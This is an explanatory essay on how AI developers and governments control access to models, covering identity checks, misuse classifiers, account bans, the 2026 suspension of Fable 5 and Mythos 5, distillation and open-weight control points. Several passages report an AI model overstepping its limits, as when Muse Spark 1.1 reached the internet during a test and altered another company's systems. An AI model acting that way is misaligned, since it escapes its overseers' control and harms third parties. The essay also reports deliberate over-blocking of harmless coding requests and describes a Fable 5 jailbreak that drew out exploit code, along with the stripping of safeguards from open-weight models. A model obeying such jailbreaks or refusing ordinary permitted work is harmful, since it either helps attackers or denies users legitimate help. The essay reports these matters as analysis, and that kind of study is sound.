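A hosted service can refuse to serve people who won't identify themselves. Anthropic began asking some Claude users for identification in April 2026, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. Anthropic explains the procedure in *Identity verification on Claude*. Users hold a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card up to a camera, and may have to take a live selfie. Someone acting for an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Persona, an outside company, collects and holds the images.

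Anthropic applies the check selectively, for example when someone seems to be reselling Claude or using it from a country the company doesn't serve, such as China, Russia or Iran. The company bans accounts that fail it.

A company can easily get around a rule about location by setting up a subsidiary abroad. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic acknowledged that companies from China and other restricted regions were doing this, and extended its ban to cover them. Since September 2025, it has barred organisations anywhere in the world from using Claude if companies based in unsupported regions own more than half of them, directly or indirectly.

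Such rules work only if the operator knows who its customers are. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic reports that Moonshot reached Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Attackers can also use a legitimate customer's credentials. Criminals whom Anthropic links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money, used one victim's API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

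### Screening requests and keeping records

Operators can also look at what customers ask for. OpenAI and Anthropic both run classifiers, smaller AI systems that check conversations for signs of misuse as they happen. In riskier cases, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), if a classifier suspects a violation, the service can pause the answer while a larger model reviews the conversation. If the larger model judges that the answer breaks the rules, the user never receives it.

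Classifiers miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones. Attackers sometimes find a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. To allow for this, Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this safety margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. These blocks affect programmers whose ordinary work resembles an attack. Anthropic still thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or 80 years, on a single Nvidia A100 GPU to look for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 that would work across many kinds of request. It also has a procedure for dealing with jailbreaks found after release.

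Some misuse doesn't show in any single conversation. Anthropic found a network of more than 20 dating apps in which Claude played about three quarters of the people whose profiles users saw. These personas sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The apps defrauded users by charging them to exchange messages with people who didn't exist, but each conversation looked like ordinary role play, and Claude stayed in character in nearly all of those that Anthropic sampled.

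Operators therefore keep records and look for patterns in them. When OpenAI's classifiers flag something, the company may review other conversations on the same account, partly to tell persistent attackers from security researchers who ask similar questions. For Fable 5, Anthropic required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, and admitted that the policy hurt it with customers. Organisations with confidential files have an obvious reason to object to the policy.

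These records can reveal a lot. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. One customer, whom Anthropic believes is probably affiliated with the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance-camera data about one person and asked whether they were behaving abnormally. Another customer's requests exposed working credentials for a Russian government database. Both had chosen a Chinese service, but their data reached an American company. If Anthropic's account is right, customers of a hosted service can't be sure which company, or which country's government, can see what they send.

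### Closing accounts

Once an operator finds misuse, it can close the account immediately, without a court order or the user's cooperation. OpenAI (2025) reported that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including some that ran scams, cyberattacks and covert influence campaigns.

Finding the accounts is harder than closing them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams and to impersonate the police. The investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp, so OpenAI's own monitoring had apparently not caught the group first.

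A ban also covers only one company's models. OpenAI noted in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. The people behind the dating apps used Claude for the conversations and other models for suggested replies and profile pictures. After banning them, Anthropic told the other companies what it had found. Without such cooperation, a determined user who is banned may just switch to a competitor.

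### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards kept Fable 5's users from the same abilities, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 was potentially more serious than one of a weaker model.

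At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US export control directive barring all foreign nationals from using two of its models. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department issued the directive, according to *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. It was the first export control aimed at specific AI models (Chow, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, 2026). Earlier controls had covered chips and the tools for making them.

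The directive took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Late that evening, Amazon's cloud division said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. Anthropic's other models kept running.

Anthropic's existing identity checks would not have solved the problem, because they accept driving licences, which usually don't show citizenship. Many people also reach Claude without an Anthropic account. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, points out that businesses build such models into internal tools, sales platforms and automated agents. A foreign employee might use Fable 5 through an employer's software, and Anthropic would see only the employer. As a result, Americans also lost access under an order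 about foreigners.

The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. Early coverage, including Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (2026), linked the order to a jailbreak posted on X on 10 June. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers instead. Their prompts had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

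Anthropic complied but disputed the finding and the procedure. It argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt the release of new frontier models. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent and fair process set out in law. Officials had given the company only verbal evidence before the suspension.

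To test whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything new, Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could produce the disputed exploit demonstration. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, and Kimi K2.7, which a US order to Anthropic could not affect.

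Anthropic had lost its newest product over the claim it was testing, so outside opinion matters here. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research. He found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Anthropic's tests show that weaker models could do what was demonstrated, but the government may have feared that people would extend the technique to abilities that only the underlying Mythos model had. Anthropic says that the technique exposed none of those abilities, and the government hasn't published its own assessment.

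The two sides negotiated for the next two and a half weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When Fable 5 blocks a request, it now tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

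On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Stanciuc reported that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to new models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for their research.

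The episode shows how fast a hosted model can change. Fable 5 became unavailable within hours of the directive, and when it returned, every user got a new safeguard at once. The publisher of a downloaded program would have had to persuade each user to install an update. But the same speed allowed the government to cut off the model before giving written reasons or before Anthropic could respond to them.

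Without published reasons, it is also hard to rule out other motives. Anthropic had already fallen out with the administration by refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a supply-chain blacklist. No public evidence shows that the dispute influenced the directive, and Reuters reported that Anthropic's relations with parts of the government had been improving.

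There was no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak has to be before a government should act. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposed measure would score a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion.

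### Governments and the first users of new models

The US government next intervened before the public had access. On 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, opened it only to a small group of partners, whose names it gave to officials. About 20 customers had approval then. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (cited in McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*).

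OpenAI complied but objected, saying that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. The restriction lasted 13 days. CAISI led the review, which also involved the commerce and treasury secretaries and the national cyber director, and OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*. Altman said the company had made many changes during the talks.

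Because the government acted before release, no customer lost a tool they relied on. The government could also pick out individual companies, which had proved impossible with Fable 5, because OpenAI started with a list of known partners rather than an open service with millions of users. A developer that publishes weights can't limit a release this way, since any partner that received the file could pass it on.

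An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 invites developers to submit their most advanced models for up to 30 days of vetting before release. The process is officially voluntary, but OpenAI had a strong reason to agree, because it received its request two weeks after the government had shut off a competitor's models.

In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the Trump administration had taken over deciding which companies could use new frontier models early. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen these partners themselves. A White House official denied that the administration gives approvals and said that companies alone decide the timing and scope of a release. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports both accounts. The denial is hard to reconcile with the terms on which GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5 reached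 their users in June.

Outsiders can't check how the selection works. The White House finished a framework for testing frontier models in August but hasn't made it public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted it published, and that the administration had shown it mainly to big companies. The plan exempts open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Companies are eager to join the "trusted partner" programme for early access, but people outside the administration know little about it, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*. A company that gets a new model weeks before its competitors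 gains an advantage, and companies left out have no published criteria to appeal to.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The Act also entitles a provider to the reasons for a measure and, except in urgent cases, a chance to respond first, neither of which Anthropic had in June.

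A restriction on the EU market would also be easier to carry out than a rule about nationality, because operators already block whole countries. Some users would still hide their location.

### Distillation and resold accounts

An operator can refuse future requests, but it can't take back the answers it has already given. This matters most for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely distil their own models, but a competitor can also do it with the answers it has collected. Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from distilling Claude, and Anthropic says several Chinese companies have done so secretly and on a huge scale.

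In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, as Fortune (2026) reported. All three companies appear again in its September report, along with four others. For five of the seven, the report gives totals:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
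| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The total is about 190 million, nearly twelve times February's figure. Better detection and the larger number of companies may explain some of the increase. Still, if the figures are roughly right, closing thousands of accounts did not stop the companies from coming back.

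Resellers are a large part of the reason. Proxy services, known as transfer stations, open accounts in bulk under false identities or use stolen credentials, then sell access to people Anthropic won't serve. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool, which also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Some resellers also record their customers' conversations and sell the transcripts. According to Anthropic, SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought such transcripts, and MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. A developer can therefore train on Claude's answers without sending Claude any requests itself, so Anthropic has no developer account to close.

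Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one by one. It has also made Claude's answers less useful for training other models, for example by showing a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. The best evidence that such measures help comes from Zhipu, which tried to distil Fable 5's cybersecurity skills before releasing GLM-5.3. Anthropic says that Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and that Zhipu's staff switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought those were less well protected. So the safeguards protected Fable 5, but Zhipu could still learn from other American models.

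On 8 September, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of how these companies developed models.

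The agencies advised American companies to watch for unusual patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers. A customer wrongly suspected of distilling would also get worse answers and might not know it.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry described distillation as a common and neutral technique, said that some American companies had distilled Chinese models, and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as smears.

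The two governments are partly arguing about different things. The American agencies accept distillation as a legitimate technique, but object to the Chinese companies secretly making large-scale use of services they aren't allowed to use. China's commerce ministry, as Xinhua reports its reply, defends the technique but doesn't address the false accounts. Anthropic's detailed counts make it hard to believe that nothing happened, although Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and outsiders can't inspect its logs.

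Some of the agencies' details are doubtful. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025. They also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5, but Anthropic names only its Opus models in its account of Moonshot's campaign. The public could use Fable 5 for less than three weeks in all before Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July. That would still have been long enough to gather a lot of data, since Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

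It is uncertain how much distillation contributed to any Chinese model, but an operator can't control a model distilled from its own. Anthropic's safeguards don't carry over to a model that someone else trains on Claude's answers. In Anthropic's experiments, a distilled model could help people acquire dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the training conversations contained little about either subject. Most of the companies Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude also publish their models' weights, so anyone can download whatever those models learned from Claude.

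## What control remains once a model's weights are public?

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from every customer within hours. Moonshot can't do that with Kimi K3, because anyone has been able to keep a copy of its weights since July 2026. But people still need somewhere to get the model and hardware to run it on, and a government can pressure many of the companies involved.

### What the developer gives up

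Once a model's weights are public, the developer can remove them from its own page but can't delete the copies other people have downloaded. If someone finds a flaw in the model, the developer can't force an update. Each user has to download the corrected version, and anyone who prefers the flawed one can keep it. The developer can see requests to its own service, but not how people use copies elsewhere.

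Users who can download a model's weights can remove the safeguards trained into it. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China estimates that removing them from Zhipu's newest model takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that removal takes minutes for some open models. The article also describes how Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit, asked a Chinese model without its guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. This shows that the model no longer refused the request, but it doesn't show whether the answer would have worked.

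After publishing a model's weights, the developer can still withhold the weights of its next model or publish them under a stricter licence. The House report says that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. But IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) points out that a company can keep using a copy it already has. If the company is cut off from newer models, it will fall behind as they come out.

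### Who can still refuse

Six kinds of organisation stand between a published model and at least some of its users.

| Control point | What it can see | What it can refuse | Who can compel it | How a user gets round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Requests, answers and the paying account | A request, a customer or a whole model | Governments where it has offices, servers or customers | Another host, or a private copy |
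| Gateway | The traffic it passes on, and which host receives it | The same, for that traffic | The same | An account with the host itself |
| Download site | Which account or internet address fetches a file | To carry the file | The same | Another site, or a copy from someone who has one |
| Cloud company renting out machines | The customer's identity and hardware use, but normally not the text | An account, or access to chips | Its own government, and the US through rules on American chips | Another cloud company, or owned hardware |
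| App store | Which apps people install | To list an app | Governments of the countries where it operates | The service's website |
| Employer or public agency | What runs on its own systems, if it checks | Use by staff, or a supplier's product | Legislators, regulators and large customers | A personal device or account |

Hosts have the most power, because they see the text and can refuse individual requests. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls on models, argues that companies providing access are often best placed to act against misuse. But a refused customer can move to another host, and some of the busiest hosts on OpenRouter are Chinese. The US government could order American gateways to stop sending requests to Chinese hosts, but that order couldn't stop customers from opening accounts with those hosts directly.

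Investigators can also have less evidence when an attacker runs a model privately instead of through a host. The House report describes breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October 2026, in which, according to public reports, the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. If the tool called a hosted service, the company running that service may have a record of the attack, but if the attacker ran the model privately, investigators have no such company to ask.

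Download sites are most useful as a point of control on the day of release. The US could order Hugging Face, an American company, to remove a model, but after a few months the file is on thousands of other machines. Alibaba also runs a Chinese equivalent, ModelScope. An export control on open models would require developers to check who was downloading them. Just Security argues that this would destroy the core of open access while doing little about domestic misuse.

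Cloud companies are a more promising target for a government that wants to limit heavy use. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published if they apply at the right points. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that restricts sales of American AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from remotely using chips abroad that they can't buy at home (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). Such a rule works even if nobody knows which model a customer runs, but it makes little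 difference to a model that fits on a gaming card.

App stores have much less influence over open-weight models, because most AI apps are front ends for a hosted service. In February 2025, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea after the country's privacy regulator raised concerns. People who already had the app could keep using it, the website still worked, and the suspension didn't affect the published weights.

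An employer can forbid a model on its own systems, but it first has to know the model is there. DoorDash, the American food delivery company, told the House committees that its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. It had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. DoorDash said it could replace most of them almost immediately, but replacing one that was built into a larger system would take about six months.

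### The American debate over Chinese models

Kimi K3 made these control points a political question in Washington. *Trump under Pressure from All Sides over Chinese AI Surge* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reports that White House officials said Moonshot had built the model by distilling Anthropic's most powerful model. On 20 July, four days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Axios reported on the measures the Trump administration had considered. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) summarises them.

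In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber director's office considered warning businesses about Chinese models. A proposed executive order would have made American hosts guarantee the security of the Chinese models they served and accept liability if someone compromised them. Commerce officials also drafted rules that would have used supply-chain security powers against Chinese open models.

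Officials who worried about the effect on innovation had blocked these plans, but several of them had left by July. The administration now favoured procurement rules, the threat of placement on the Entity List and publicity about security flaws. One of Axios' sources called this approach "slower and more durable" than a ban.

The Entity List is probably a weaker tool than that debate implied. It mainly restricts what Americans may export to a company, and downloading free model weights exports nothing to their developer. ChinaTechNews.com says a listing effectively blocks American access to a company's technology without a licence, but Zhipu is already listed, and its GLM models are among the open-weight models that American companies use most on Vercel's and Databricks' gateways. There may be no payment to block either, since Airbnb and DoorDash told the House committees that they had never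 paid a Chinese model developer. Treasury sanctions could go further, because they can forbid Americans to deal with a company at all. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the administration could impose them on Chinese companies found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation.

On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other technology companies responded with a letter urging policymakers not to restrict open-weight models broadly (Miller, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*). They warned that premature restrictions would undermine competition and drive more users to Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). Lawfare reported that the letter later had over 230 signatories besides Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta.

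That warning makes more sense if the rule covers American open-weight models as well as Chinese ones, because customers abroad who want to run a model themselves would then have mainly Chinese models to choose from. It makes little sense as an objection to a rule that covers only Chinese models. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the outcome, since it sells chips to companies that run open-weight models.

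David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Axios' sources said big AI companies or their allies had proposed restrictions on open models every few months. However, OpenAI signed the industry letter, according to TechRadar's *Open-weighted AI can 'strengthen safety and cybersecurity' and 'accelerate innovation'*. OpenAI may still have lobbied for restrictions, but the closed laboratories' public positions were less uniform than Sacks suggested.

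In late August the White House was still considering a ban (Hess, 2026, *US still pinning down AI approach*). By mid-October it had neither imposed one nor added any more Chinese developers to the Entity List over distillation (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Sacks suggested that Anthropic's new technical defences against distillation reduced the need for the government to step in.

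Congress concentrated on what the government buys. The China FIREWALL Act, which two representatives introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. The Senate's version of the 2027 defence bill would impose a similar rule on the Department of Defense and names ten developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu. By mid-October, the full House had passed its own version of the bill, but the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

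Administration officials next discussed a milder measure, Reuters reported on 18 November. It would make American companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. Three people described the plan as a way to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, which carries the report.

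Two days later, the House committees published their report. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of its 12 recommendations, which include keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and creating an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. These are proposals, and at the start of December American companies could generally still download Kimi or Qwen, adapt it and sell a product based on it.

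### What a ban would reach

A ban would work fastest against American hosts. If the government told them to stop serving Kimi K3, their customers' next requests would fail, much as Fable 5's users lost access in June. Gateways could drop the model just as quickly, and Hugging Face could take down the file. A company that had its own copy would also have to stop using it, but the copy would keep working. The government would therefore depend on the company to obey, or on somebody to discover that it hadn't.

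It can be hard to find out which products use a public model. The House report notes that companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Anysphere, which makes the coding program Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on one of Moonshot's models. The public learned this only because an independent developer identified the underlying model. Company accounts may not help, because a company that licenses a model for free has no payment to its developer to record.

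The Senate's defence bill tries to deal with renamed models by covering "derivative models", including those made by further training, compression, merging or distillation. An investigator can often tell that one model is a modified copy of another by comparing their weights. The rule would be much harder to enforce for distillation, which leaves no such trace because the new model can have entirely different weights.

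MacCarthy thinks the difficulty of a ban is exaggerated. He quotes the reporter Tony Peng's version of the usual objection, that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers. MacCarthy replies that bad actors would still have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on clouds like Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's, all of which US law can reach. He adds that governments also ban guns and child sexual abuse material, even though some criminals still obtain them.

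The reply is convincing about ordinary businesses. A bank or an airline won't build its customer service on an illegal model, and most of the hosted use in the United States would probably stop. It is much less convincing about capable attackers, who can download the file from a Chinese site and run it on a private server or a foreign cloud. The comparison with guns is also weak, because confiscating a gun leaves one fewer in circulation, but anyone with a copy of a model can make more. MacCarthy accepts that offshore companies and users are the real enforcement problem and proposes cooperating with China on narrow, shared dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

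China's army is the clearest example of a user that American rules can't reach. The House committees found a Chinese military project that required models from four Chinese companies to work on a network with no internet connection. Models on such a network don't need a host, gateway or app store, and nobody outside it can see what they do.

A ban that covered only American hosts could send more user data to China, which is one of the government's worries. Airbnb says it runs its Chinese models only through approved service providers in the United States, and the House committees accept that running the models there greatly reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. If small companies and individuals lost their American hosts, some would switch to DeepSeek's or Moonshot's own services, and their data would go to those companies.

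### Why open-weight models escaped vetting

In August, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. It covers the best closed American models and exempts open-weight ones, according to three unnamed people who spoke to Dahlkamp and colleagues. The White House has given no official reason for the exemption. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models were not yet as capable as the best American models, which may have made testing them seem less urgent. MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association.

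The Biden administration's export rule of January 2025 covered the weights of certain closed models but excluded published ones, as *The Open Weight Paradox* points out. The later directive against Fable 5 also applied to closed models. American controls have therefore applied mainly to models that their developers could already withdraw.

MacCarthy objects that publishing a model's weights doesn't make the model any safer. During a cybersecurity test, a mistake by the testing company let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet, and the model altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the model's successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in holding the new model to a lower standard just because its weights will be public.

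Testing before release matters most for open models, because nobody can recall them once they are published. A common defence of the exemption is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can also defeat a closed model's safeguards, through distillation or further training. A stronger answer is that testers can measure what a model can do without its safeguards while the developer can still decide not to publish it. After publication, the results can only be used to warn people.

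Vetting would still depend on the developer's consent, and the US government has little leverage over a Chinese company that gives its models away. MacCarthy proposes making compliance with American safety rules a condition of access to the American market. That would give Chinese developers a reason to cooperate, but only if the US government were willing to enforce a ban on those that didn't.

The argument that open models are too weak to need vetting has also become weaker since August. In September, according to the House report, an American frontier developer found that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattacks on its own at about the level of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House report concludes that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be safely six months behind in cybersecurity. A five-month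 gap is within the range that AISI had already measured, but it means that withholding Mythos Preview kept that level of ability from the public for only about five months.

### When X restricted Grok

In one case, a company restricted a hosted image generation tool while people could still make the same kind of images on their own machines. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's assistant, to undress women and sometimes children in photographs other people had posted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days.

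On 9 January, X limited Grok's image generation on its network to paying subscribers. Within days, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and X announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. These measures did not affect open-weight image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which run on an ordinary gaming graphics card. Users had long since adapted those generators to make sexual images.

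The estimate of three million covers only images Grok produced on X, not those made with other tools, so it can't show whether the total fell or by how much. But on X, users had only needed to type a sentence under somebody's photograph, and Grok then posted the result where the victim and everyone else could see it. Making one at home required a suitable graphics card and the patience to install some software. Most casual users probably didn't go to that trouble, but anyone determined to make the images could still do so.

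## How did control of file sharing and encryption software work out?

Courts and governments partly succeeded in controlling file sharing and encryption software, though many people remember both as impossible to control. A court order kept Napster offline in 2001, and for most of the 1990s American export rules kept strong encryption out of the web browsers that American companies supplied abroad. Such restrictions usually worked against companies that had to keep a service running or wanted to keep selling a product, but usually failed against copies that people already had.

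### Napster's central index

Napster, launched in 1999, let people copy music from each other's computers. *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, describes how it worked. A new user downloaded a free program and chose a user name and password. Whenever the user logged in, the program sent Napster's servers the names of the music files in the user's shared folder, and the servers added them to an index of the files available at that moment. Another user could search the index by title or artist, and a server replied with a list of matching files. When that user picked a file, the server gave their computer the internet address of the computer that held it. The two computers then transferred the file directly, without sending it through Napster's servers.

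Record companies sued Napster, and they may have owned or administered more than 70% of the files available through it. The court refused to hold Napster liable for its design alone, since people could also use the system lawfully. But the recording industry's trade association had told Napster about more than 12,000 infringing files, and Napster could search its index and close accounts. The court concluded that Napster would probably be liable on two grounds: it knew of specific infringements and kept helping people commit them, and it profited from copying it had the power to stop.

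Napster now had to use that power as fully as it could, and *A&M Records v. Napster* (Beezer, 2002) describes how it tried. The record companies supplied the artist, the title and at least one file name for each recording they wanted blocked, and Napster had to keep searching its index for matches. Its first filter compared text, so users could get round it by changing the spelling. In mid-2001 Napster switched off file transfers to install a filter that recognised recordings by their sound. That filter also missed some, and the trial judge ordered Napster to keep transfers off until it had made every effort to reduce the misses to zero. The Ninth Circuit upheld the order in 2002, and Napster never reopened in its old form.

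Millions of people still had the Napster program and their music. But without Napster's servers they couldn't search each other's collections, unless they moved to one of the smaller networks that imitated Napster.

### Gnutella, Kazaa and the Grokster case

Napster's best-known successors had no central index. On Gnutella, each computer lists only its own files, and a search passes from one computer to the next. Kazaa's network, FastTrack, turned some users' faster machines into "supernodes", which indexed the files of the computers connected to them and answered searches. Film studios and record companies sued Grokster, which gave away a program that used FastTrack, and StreamCast, whose free Morpheus program used Gnutella.

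In 2004 the Ninth Circuit ruled for both firms because neither could see what users copied or close their accounts. The court agreed with the trial judge that people could keep sharing files "with little or no interruption" even if both firms switched off every computer they controlled (opinion reprinted in Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2004).

The networks still depended on their makers to some extent. StreamCast had originally used FastTrack too. After a licensing dispute, FastTrack's owners sent a software upgrade to everyone except StreamCast's users, who could then share files only with each other and with Kazaa and Grokster users who hadn't upgraded. The owners also ran machines that identified online supernodes for users' programs. The court considered such links too incidental to make Grokster or StreamCast liable. But the upgrade had split a supposedly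 decentralised network, because most people installed what the company sent them.

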